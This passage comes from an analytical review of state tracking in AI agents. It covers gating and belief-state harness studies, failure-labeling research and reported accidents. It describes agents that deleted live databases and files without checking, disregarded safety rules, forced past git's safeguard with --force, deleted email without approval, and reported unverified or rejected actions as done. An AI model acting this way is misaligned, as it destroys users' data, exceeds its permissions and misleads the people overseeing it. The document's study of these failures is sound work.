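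Blocking stopped every change that broke one of the rules, but more than a third of runs still contained a wrong change. A change can follow the rules and still be wrong, for instance if the agent books a flight the customer didn't want. Such changes were the smaller model's main problem. It attempted a rule-breaking change in only 7 of 200 runs, and blocking had no clear effect on its pass rate, which went from 73.0 to 75.5 percent.

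The methods ranked differently on PM-Bench, which simulates a week of appointments and errands. At each of 80 steps, the agent must pick the tasks that are due. Some become due when an event appears in the text, and others depend on a clock or a status channel that the agent has to query. The score, F1, combines the share of chosen tasks that were due with the share of due tasks that the agent chose, and a perfect agent gets 1.

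| What the agent gets | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| List of intentions and their triggers | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directives naming tasks that are due | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gate that blocks tasks judged not due | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gate that blocks only finished or cancelled tasks | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Here the list was the best or joint best method for both models. Deciding whether a task is due requires interpreting a short story, and the program behind the directives and gates had to use a language model for that. When it used the smaller model, it recognized only 37 percent of the due tasks. The resulting gate blocked about 21 choices per run, including about 17 correct ones, so the agent did worse than with no help. Each score is an average of four runs through the same simulated week, and the gaps between scores might be different for another week.

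The list told the agent what each task was waiting for, but it did not make the agent check for it. Qwen3-235B still missed all 15 tasks that depended on a status channel. When directives reminded it to check, its queries rose from 28 to 62 per run and its share of missed tasks fell from 42 to 25 percent. Its false alarms also doubled, because it trusted the announcements and many of them were wrong.

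### When the gate is wrong

A gate needs an accurate record of the state and a correct reading of each request. Zhang and colleagues randomly changed the completed steps and dependencies in the record. Strict success fell from 98 percent to 72 percent with about 0.8 such errors per episode, to 41 percent with 1.9, and to 6 percent with 6.5.

A false entry that a step was done caused the episode to fail in all 12 cases where it was the only error. Usually the gate reported that the work was complete, and the agent relied on this and never did the step, so the gate had nothing to reject. Losing the record of a finished step caused 7 of 14 episodes to fail. Losing a dependency caused none of 16 to fail, presumably because this matters only if the user asks for the step too early.

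Small misreadings of requests also lowered success rates. When the researchers had another model reword the user's messages, the accuracy of the component that matches requests to steps fell from 100 to about 98 percent. For example, it could no longer reliably connect "the major equipment acquisition" with placing the main equipment order. Over 64 episodes, success fell from 92 to 58 percent with directives and from 100 to 78 percent with enforcement. The agents that had only the transcript or the checklist did about as well as before, because they read the requests themselves.

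All these failures left work undone, which a user can often fix later. A wrong gate could do more harm in an agent with dangerous permissions. If the gate had missed one renaming of the folders `blue` and `green`, it would approve deleting the live database and might instruct a cautious agent to proceed.

After a rejection, the agent's reply can also mislead the user. In one set of runs with the smaller model, the agent's replies described 70 of 86 rejected bookings as if they had gone through, because the agent received the rejection only at the next turn. Telling the agent immediately and letting it rewrite its reply removed the problem without lowering the success rate.

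Rules that a model writes may also vary from one attempt to the next. In the airline test, the final rules would have blocked none of the 49 changes in the reference solutions. When the researchers had the model write the rules again, using a slightly earlier rule format, the new set would have blocked 10 of the 49, mostly because it was stricter about the cheapest tickets. The researchers suggest testing each set on known cases and having any rule that fails give a warning instead of blocking the change. A program can also catch some faults without being given the right answer. In the purchasing projects, checks for missing codes, circular dependencies and leftover cancelled steps flagged every episode in which a faulty plan made the gate hold back a step that was ready.

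Token use was not the main drawback. With ten-step plans, the gated agents wrote shorter replies and so used no more tokens than the agents with only a transcript, even counting the extra calls that match requests to steps. Agents with the checklist used 34 percent more.

A correct gate can also allow actions the user never asked for. In the version with real tools, when asked for a blocked step, the smaller model sometimes carried out all the missing earlier steps first. The gate let the whole series through because each action was allowed when it happened. Restricting the agent to the requested step stopped this, and success rose from 88 to 96 percent, although with 50 episodes per condition this difference could be chance.

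### Agents that maintain the state themselves

In most deployments, the agent can't be given a perfect account of its surroundings, so it has to build its own. Two recent systems make this a separate task from acting.

*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Progression of States (PoS), which replaces the transcript with a written belief state. The belief state lists the relevant objects, their conditions and relations, and any supporting evidence. It also lists what the agent still has to find out and achieve. After each action, the model updates the belief state, and a checker running on the same model looks for contradictions, such as a microwave recorded as both open and closed. The agent reviews the checker's objections before it saves the new version.

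PoS also looks for signs that the agent is stuck. It computes a health score over the most recent steps,

H = 1 − max [P · max(S, R)]

P is the share of open items that have stayed open throughout. It is calculated separately for things to find out and things to achieve, and the outer maximum takes the worse case. S is the share of steps without progress, and R measures how often the relevant part of the state repeats. If nothing on the list has been resolved and 80 percent of steps made no progress, H is at most 0.2. When H falls below a set threshold, PoS prompts the agent to break the pattern, for example by not repeating an action that had no effect.

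The table gives results for Qwen3.7-Plus in percent. ALFWorld has simulated household tasks, LOCA-Bench has tasks with increasingly long environment descriptions, RCA-100 has software failures to diagnose, and ClinDiag has medical cases.

| Version | ALFWorld | LOCA-Bench | RCA-100 | ClinDiag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 62.7 | 43.6 | 24.3 | 38.9 |
| PoS | 88.8 | 56.4 | 38.8 | 45.0 |
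| PoS without the consistency check | 73.9 | 44.6 | 31.1 | 44.5 |
| PoS without detection of stuck agents | 73.1 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 42.4 |

These ablations keep the belief state and remove only a safeguard around it, so they provide some evidence about its effect but don't isolate it. On LOCA-Bench, the version without the consistency check scored only one point higher than the transcript, and slightly lower with the two other models Luo and colleagues tested. Writing down the state seems to help little there unless something checks what the agent writes. On ALFWorld, the unchecked version still gained 11 points, but part of that gain may come from helping stuck agents move again.

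On RCA-100, PoS used about five times as many tokens as the transcript agent, and the checker alone accounted for almost half of PoS's tokens. The part of the system that chooses actions used 21 percent fewer tokens than before.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and separates the record from the agent that does the work. A manager keeps a list of requirements, files and facts but cannot use the computer. It assigns one subtask at a time to an executor, which starts with a fresh context. An auditor with read-only access then inspects the computer and reports what has changed. The manager marks an item as completed only if the auditor's evidence supports it, whatever the executor claims.

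With Qwen3.7-Plus and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the harness raised the pass rate on WeaveBench, a set of 114 desktop and command-line tasks, from 51.8 to 80.7 percent. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the success rate rose from 69.7 to 77.2 percent. The share of tasks completed on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long desktop jobs, rose from 2.8 to 8.3 percent, but on that test the harness could also use the command line, while the baseline could only operate the screen.

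These comparisons add the record, the fresh contexts and the auditor together, so they do not isolate the record's contribution. The manager, which kept the record, used 2 to 8 percent of the tokens, while the auditor, which verified it, used 19 to 38 percent. Total token use ranged from 24 percent below the baseline on Terminal-Bench to 2.3 times the baseline on WeaveBench.

In one WeaveBench task, the baseline agent recognized that a dialog window had stopped responding but kept trying to use it for more than 400 steps. In the harness, the manager recorded the failed attempt and the evidence still missing, and later executors collected that evidence instead. A separate record can therefore help a system act on the state as well as know it, because a different part of the system decides what to do next.

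The auditor re-observes the environment without relying on the executor to decide to look, but this works only if the answer is observable there. Luo and colleagues also tested the harness, and with one of their three models it did slightly worse than the plain transcript on both diagnosis benchmarks. They attribute its uneven diagnosis results to the lack of a finished product to inspect, since progress in diagnosis means refining an uncertain hypothesis.

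Auditing also fails when the manager misunderstands the task. On Terminal-Bench's data-science tasks, success fell from 79 to 67 percent with the harness. Ma and colleagues explain that such tasks can depend on thresholds or scoring conventions that the agent cannot see. The auditor then confirms the result by comparing it with the wrong requirement.

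## Failed agent runs and reported accidents

Researchers who control the true state can tell when an agent has tracked it incorrectly. An ordinary failed run leaves only a transcript, and someone has to infer from it what state the agent was tracking. Three recent studies made such inferences for whole collections of runs. Accident reports describe agents that had real permissions and destroyed real data, but most of these reports rest on one user's account of one session.

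An agent can act wrongly on the state in four ways:

- *Never observed*: it assumed a fact that it could have checked.
- *Observed and lost*: the fact was once in its transcript, but the agent no longer had it, or did not find it, when it acted.
- *Combined wrongly*: it had the starting state and every update, but worked out the wrong result.
- *Known and disregarded*: it had the right state and acted against it.

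When a tracking shortcut fails, the agent combines updates wrongly. It may also use an outdated value even though the transcript contains the current one, as the small transformers did in the flip-flop experiments. A tracking shortcut doesn't explain why an agent never checked the current state, or why it ignored a state it had tracked correctly.

### Labeling 1,995 failures

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected 3,132 runs with a benchmark they call HORIZON. They lengthened short tasks by inserting extra steps or joining several tasks together. For the web and operating-system tasks, which account for 93 percent of the runs, they started only from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time. The agents, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, failed in 1,995 runs. A language model then sorted the failed runs into seven categories.

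| Category | Example | Is the agent wrong about the state? |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The system refuses a command, and the agent continues as if it had worked | Yes |
| Instruction | Told to spare the user's own files, the agent changes permissions on all of them | No |
| False assumption | The agent assumes it knows who owns certain files and does not check | Yes |
| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before the data transfer is complete | Not necessarily |
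| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent deletes a protected file although the ban is still in its context | No |
| History error accumulation | A command fails silently, and later commands build on its supposed result | Yes |
| Memory limitation | Notices about file ownership drop out of the context window | Yes |

Planning errors were the most common cause of failure, accounting for 64.9 percent of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5 percent of Claude's. Memory limitations accounted for 18.3 percent of GPT-5-mini's failures and 2.2 percent of Claude's. Environment errors made up 32.5 percent of Claude's failures.

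The share of failures caused by an agent losing track of the state, or being wrong about it, depends on which categories one counts. Wang, Bai and colleagues report that memory limitations, forgetting and false assumptions together account for 20.8 percent of GPT-5-mini's failures and 6.6 percent of Claude's. But this group includes cases where the agent ignored rules that were still in its context, and it excludes cases where the agent thought a refused command had succeeded. Adding the environment errors would raise Claude's share from about 7 to 39 percent. Some planning errors may also have begun with a wrong belief about the state.

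One of the published totals is also wrong. A chart of all failures puts the same group at 27.5 percent, but the combined share must fall between 6.6 and 20.8 percent. Someone may have added the two shares, which sum to 27.4. Weighted by the number of failures, the average is about 15 percent. Another chart's caption lists older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for what appear to be the same runs.

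To check the labels, two experts sorted the same 40 failures. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The language model's agreement with one human annotator was higher, at 0.84. Forty failures spread over seven categories are too few to show how reliable any one category is. Some categories are also hard to tell apart. The refused command and the silent failure in the table are nearly the same event but have different labels. This may partly explain why history error accumulation, which sounds like the typical problem of long tasks, accounts for only 0.1 percent of the operating-system failures and none elsewhere.

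The design of a task also affects how its failures are labeled. In the robot tasks, the model wrote its whole plan before the robot moved, so it had no observations to forget during the run, and 94.9 percent of the failures count as planning errors.

### Comparing the implied state with the true one

Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, a paper for a conference in May 2027, try to measure the agent's picture of the state at every step. One program reads the transcript and extracts the state that the agent seems to assume, such as which flights a customer has booked. Another derives the true state from the benchmark's own records. The weighted distance between the two is the error e, and the fidelity is F = 1 − e. They compare the fidelity with L, which is 1 if the agent's current action is valid and 0 if it is not:

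gap = L − F

A large gap means the agent is taking permissible actions while its picture of the task is wrong. A monitor that checks only whether each action is valid would miss this. The gap was between 0.62 and 0.68 on the airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark Zhang and colleagues used to test their gate. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, it reached 0.857 at steps where the agent drew an intermediate conclusion. Since L cannot exceed 1, the average fidelity at those steps was at most 0.143. However, the true state on GAIA comes from the correct answer to the question, so the measure may count an unfinished search as a wrong state.

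Errors also came in bursts on τ-bench's retail tasks. Song and Cai found more clustering and more large bursts in the real runs than in a simulation with the same average error rate but independent steps. This is further evidence against the independence assumption in the simple horizon formula. The first part of a run only weakly predicted later failure. A score based on it ranked runs that later failed above runs that later succeeded 61.6 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent, and task difficulty predicted failure about as well.

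In the household tasks of ALFWorld, agents left an incorrect belief state with probability 0.97, which fits the view that they correct themselves by looking around. But they also left successful states with probability 0.82, so they did not reliably keep correct beliefs.

These results are harder to use because Song and Cai don't name any models or report how many runs they analyzed or what share of failed runs began with a wrong state. They also don't check whether their program reads an agent's beliefs the way a person would, so some of the measured errors could come from the program rather than the agent.

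### Where errors enter a run

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several models with different roles work on one task. Of these runs, 88 were attempts at research questions such as those in GAIA. For each run, an instance of Claude read the entire transcript and identified the earliest error that contributed to the final failure.

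| Origin of the failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 | 42% |
| Fabricated fact, result or check | 25 | 26% |
| Misread or dropped observation | 10 | 11% |
| Faulty coordination between agents | 8 | 8% |
| Fault in a tool or interface | 7 | 7% |
| Defective task description | 4 | 4% |
| Fault in the environment | 1 | 1% |

Fabricated facts, which the agent never observed, and dropped observations, which it lost, together account for 35 of the 95 runs (37 percent). The largest category is bad choices by agents that had the information they needed. The study also reports that "task and knowledge state" was the first thing to go wrong in 71 runs, but this covers goals and plans as well as facts about the surroundings.

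The error typically occurred 18 percent of the way through the run. In 68 runs, the transcript contained evidence against it before the failure. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7. In 41 they had it in their input and never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, a checking agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified.

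These figures come only from failed runs. An agent that notices contrary evidence and corrects itself is more likely to succeed, and a successful run would not be in the sample. The finding that none of the agents' attempts at repair fully removed the error has the same limitation. The study shows what uncorrected errors look like, but it can't show how often agents correct their errors.

People did not check Claude's labels in the usual way, but Wang, Wen and colleagues compared them with existing human labels for 88 of the runs. The human labels mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude chose the same step in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. The two sets of labels mark slightly different things, so some of the 37 earlier steps are compatible with the human labels.

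The human labels also had a problem. In 26 of the 58 runs in one part of the collection, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The human labelers blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of those 25 failures. Researchers found this with a plain text search, so it doesn't depend on Claude's judgment.

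Claude also judged from the transcripts that checking beliefs against the environment before acting could have caught the error in 41 of the 95 runs, and that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35. Nobody tested these judgments by rerunning the tasks with the remedies in place. In 92 of the runs, the agents changed nothing in any shared or outside system, so the collection contains almost nothing like the deletion of a live database.

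### Facts that agents did not check

The evidence for such losses comes from user reports. In several well-known accidents, the agent relied on a fact it could probably have checked with one command.

In the simplest case, from July 2025, the agent had only one update to track. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move the contents of one folder into a new one. By his account, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent assumed it had succeeded and went on to move the files. Windows can treat a move to a missing folder as an instruction to rename the file. Gupta concluded that each file had received the same name and overwritten the one before it.

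In September 2026, a developer on Windows asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror, or duplicate, of a software project. The existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy, according to *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report based on the developer's post. The copy contained 614 junctions, which are links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files it found there. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and 48,218, by the developer's reckoning, to the live project. The deletion took 103 seconds and had finished by the time the agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something.

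One command would have shown that the folders were links. The agent may have already seen this, for instance if it had read the existing script and that script created the junctions. If so, it later lost track of the fact. Either way, the length of the run explains little, because it took the agent only one action to run the script that deleted tens of thousands of files.

A case from two months earlier is harder to classify. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates it to July 28, 2026. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that a developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a tool that compares a database's structure with a series of recorded changes by replaying those changes in a disposable "shadow" database. The agent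 gave Prisma the live database's address for the shadow database.

Prisma, the company behind the tool, explains that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without requiring confirmation. The tool usually creates that database itself, but many hosting services do not allow this, so their users have to supply the address of a database to use. In this case, the tool cleared all 22 tables and rebuilt the structure from an outdated set of changes. It did not recreate two of the tables because the outdated set did not include them.

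Antipov's headline describes this as mistaking the live environment for a test one. If so, the agent either never checked where the address led or had lost track of it. But the agent may have known that the address was live and not known that the option leads to deletion. It would then have had the right state but the wrong idea of the command's effect, which is δ in the rule q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t). Reading the tool's documentation would have helped with that, but better state tracking would not have.

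In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, a software company. Clauday's *Cursor + Opus 4.6 wiped a production database in 9 seconds*, a summary on a news aggregator, reports that the agent found an old access key in an unrelated folder. It used the key to have the hosting company, Railway, delete the storage volume that held the database. When asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. In the version that the company's founder published, it also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment and had not checked. On this account, the agent never observed that the deletion would affect the live database, and it also disregarded rules that it knew.

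In most of these reports, readers must infer the agent's belief from its commands. *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, a user's post on Cursor's forum, is an exception because it includes the agent's reasoning from before the deletion. The agent wrote that "the build folder may not have been fully cleared". According to the user, it did not check whether this was true before running a series of recursive delete commands, which remove a folder and everything inside it.

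### Rules that were lost or ignored

Permissions and prohibitions are also part of the state. In early 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to her email. She had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. By her account, the inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its context, which removed her instruction, and the agent began deleting messages without asking. If she identified the cause correctly, this is a clear case of information that was observed and lost.

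The agent had previously worked well on a small test inbox. Small transformers similarly fail on sequences longer than those in training, but this agent failed because the software around the model had removed the rule, so even a perfect state tracker could not have followed it. Storing the rule outside the part of the context that the software compresses would prevent this kind of loss.

Wang, Bai and colleagues describe a similar failure in an email agent. At the start of a session, its user told it never to answer requests from outside the organization. Hundreds of turns later, it replied to a polite message from outside, although the rule was still in its context. Their account gives no date, model or log, and they call another incident in the same list a "conceptual illustration", so the account is weak evidence that such failures happen in practice. But the two cases show why an operator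 can't infer the cause of a failure from the agent's behavior. Both agents broke a standing instruction about email, the first because it no longer had the instruction and the second, apparently, because it did not apply the rule it still had.

Giving an agent accurate information about its target does not always prevent harmful actions. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute replayed an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate.

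### Tracking errors, permissions and backups

The table sorts the five main accidents by their most likely cause.

| Accident | What the agent had wrong | Likely cause | What let the error do damage | Could a tracking shortcut be involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | The new folder did not exist | Never observed | Moving files could overwrite others | Unlikely, since there was only one update |
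| Inbox, early 2026 | It still needed approval | Observed and lost | The agent could delete email by itself | No, if compression removed the rule |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The deletion would reach live data | Never observed, and rules disregarded | A powerful key, and backups on the same volume | No sign of one |
| Live database, July 2026 | The address was live, or the option wipes data | Never observed, or effect of the command unknown | Full access to the live database | Possible, if it confused two addresses |
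| 48,000 files, September 2026 | The folders were links | Never observed | No current remote copy | No sign of one |

None of these accounts describes a long series of changes that the agent had to combine, let alone the swaps by reference on which models fail soonest in laboratory tests. The accidents therefore provide almost no direct evidence that tracking shortcuts cause harm. They don't rule it out either, because a user who sees only that the agent deleted the wrong folder has no reason to report how many times the folders had changed names.

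The reported accident that best fits an error in combining updates is a deletion from August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes it to a "variable collision", which usually means that two parts of a program use the same name for different things, so one value replaces the other. If the name held the path of the folder to delete, the agent missed an overwrite, which belongs to one of the easier levels of update. In another case that month, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup. If the agent had set the backup's location itself and then confused it with another path, it lost track of a value. But it may just have mistyped the path, as its reported apology ("Sorry,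 typo") suggests.

The accidents better fit the broader sense of "shortcut" that Geirhos and colleagues use, a rule that works on familiar cases but fails on others. Commands to create a folder almost always succeed, and most things that look like folders are folders. An agent that assumes both without checking will save time and be right in nearly every session. This plausibly describes the behavior, but the cause remains a guess because nobody has examined the models' internals during such an accident.

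Permissions and backups explain the size of the losses better than state tracking does. The developer who lost 48,000 files had no up-to-date copy on another machine, and the script also damaged the local history that Git, a version-control program, could have used to restore older versions. Claude Code has a sandbox that limits which files a command can reach, but Antipov notes that it does not work on Windows without an additional Linux layer. In the PocketOS case, Railway kept the backups on the volume that the agent deleted. The website's owner lost less because most of the content was still in backups and other sources.

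These protections work even if the agent has tracked the state incorrectly. But an enforcement gate would have stopped the cleanup script only if the gate's own record showed which folders were links.

Human approval does not always prevent these accidents. In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees* (Gaubert, 2026), a programmer describes asking Claude Code to remove one outdated worktree, a separate working copy of a project. The agent suggested a wider cleanup, he approved it without much thought, and the agent deleted all 29 of his active worktrees along with their unsaved changes. Git normally checks for such changes and refuses to remove a worktree that contains them, but the agent had turned this check off by adding the option `--force`.

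### What case reports cannot show

Accident reports don't show how often agents fail, because they leave out the total number of sessions. Ten deleted databases could come from ten thousand risky sessions or from ten billion, and those rates would call for very different responses. A rise in reports may only mean that more people use agents. Dramatic losses also attract more attention than small ones, especially when the agent apologizes. An error that a backup repaired in five minutes will probably never become public.

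Several articles may also rest on a single witness. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* cites TechRadar as its source. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relies on a Reddit post that its author has since deleted. Antipov adds that nobody has independently confirmed the extent of the loss. The mechanism is plausible and the numbers are consistent, but the three news stories should not be counted as independent confirmations.

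Even detailed evidence can lead people to the wrong cause. In March 2026, a user reported that Claude Code was discarding his unsaved work every ten minutes. *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* (Bob, 2026) describes his evidence as thorough, with more than 95 log entries at exact ten-minute intervals, a live reproduction, and monitoring that found no other program touching the files. His diagnosis was wrong, and most accident reports include much less evidence.

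An agent's own explanation of a failure is not enough to establish the cause. When a user asks why it deleted a database, the model generates a new answer from a transcript that now includes the deletion and the user's anger. That answer may be accurate about the commands, which anyone can check, but wrong about why the agent ran them. Mouseli and Moayedi's patching experiments give a specific reason for caution, because Qwen3-8B's answers about a file lock depended on different activity inside the model than its commands did.

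Accident reports also leave out the runs that went well, which makes it hard to tell which of an agent's habits are dangerous. Suppose agents fail to check for links before 95 percent of all cleanup jobs, and before 95 percent of the jobs that end in accidents. The missing check would look like the cause, but agents that did check would have had accidents just as often. If agents instead skip the check in only 5 percent of ordinary jobs but in 95 percent of those that end in accidents, skipping it is a likely cause. Accident reports alone can't distinguish these two cases, because the check is missing in 95 percent of the accidents in both.

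For the same reason, reported accidents can't show how likely the five conditions for a harmful tracking error are. All five were met in every reported loss that such an error caused. Companies that run agents can better estimate the odds because their logs include successful sessions. They could count the irreversible commands, check how often the agent inspected the target first, and compare how often commands hit the wrong target with and without an inspection.
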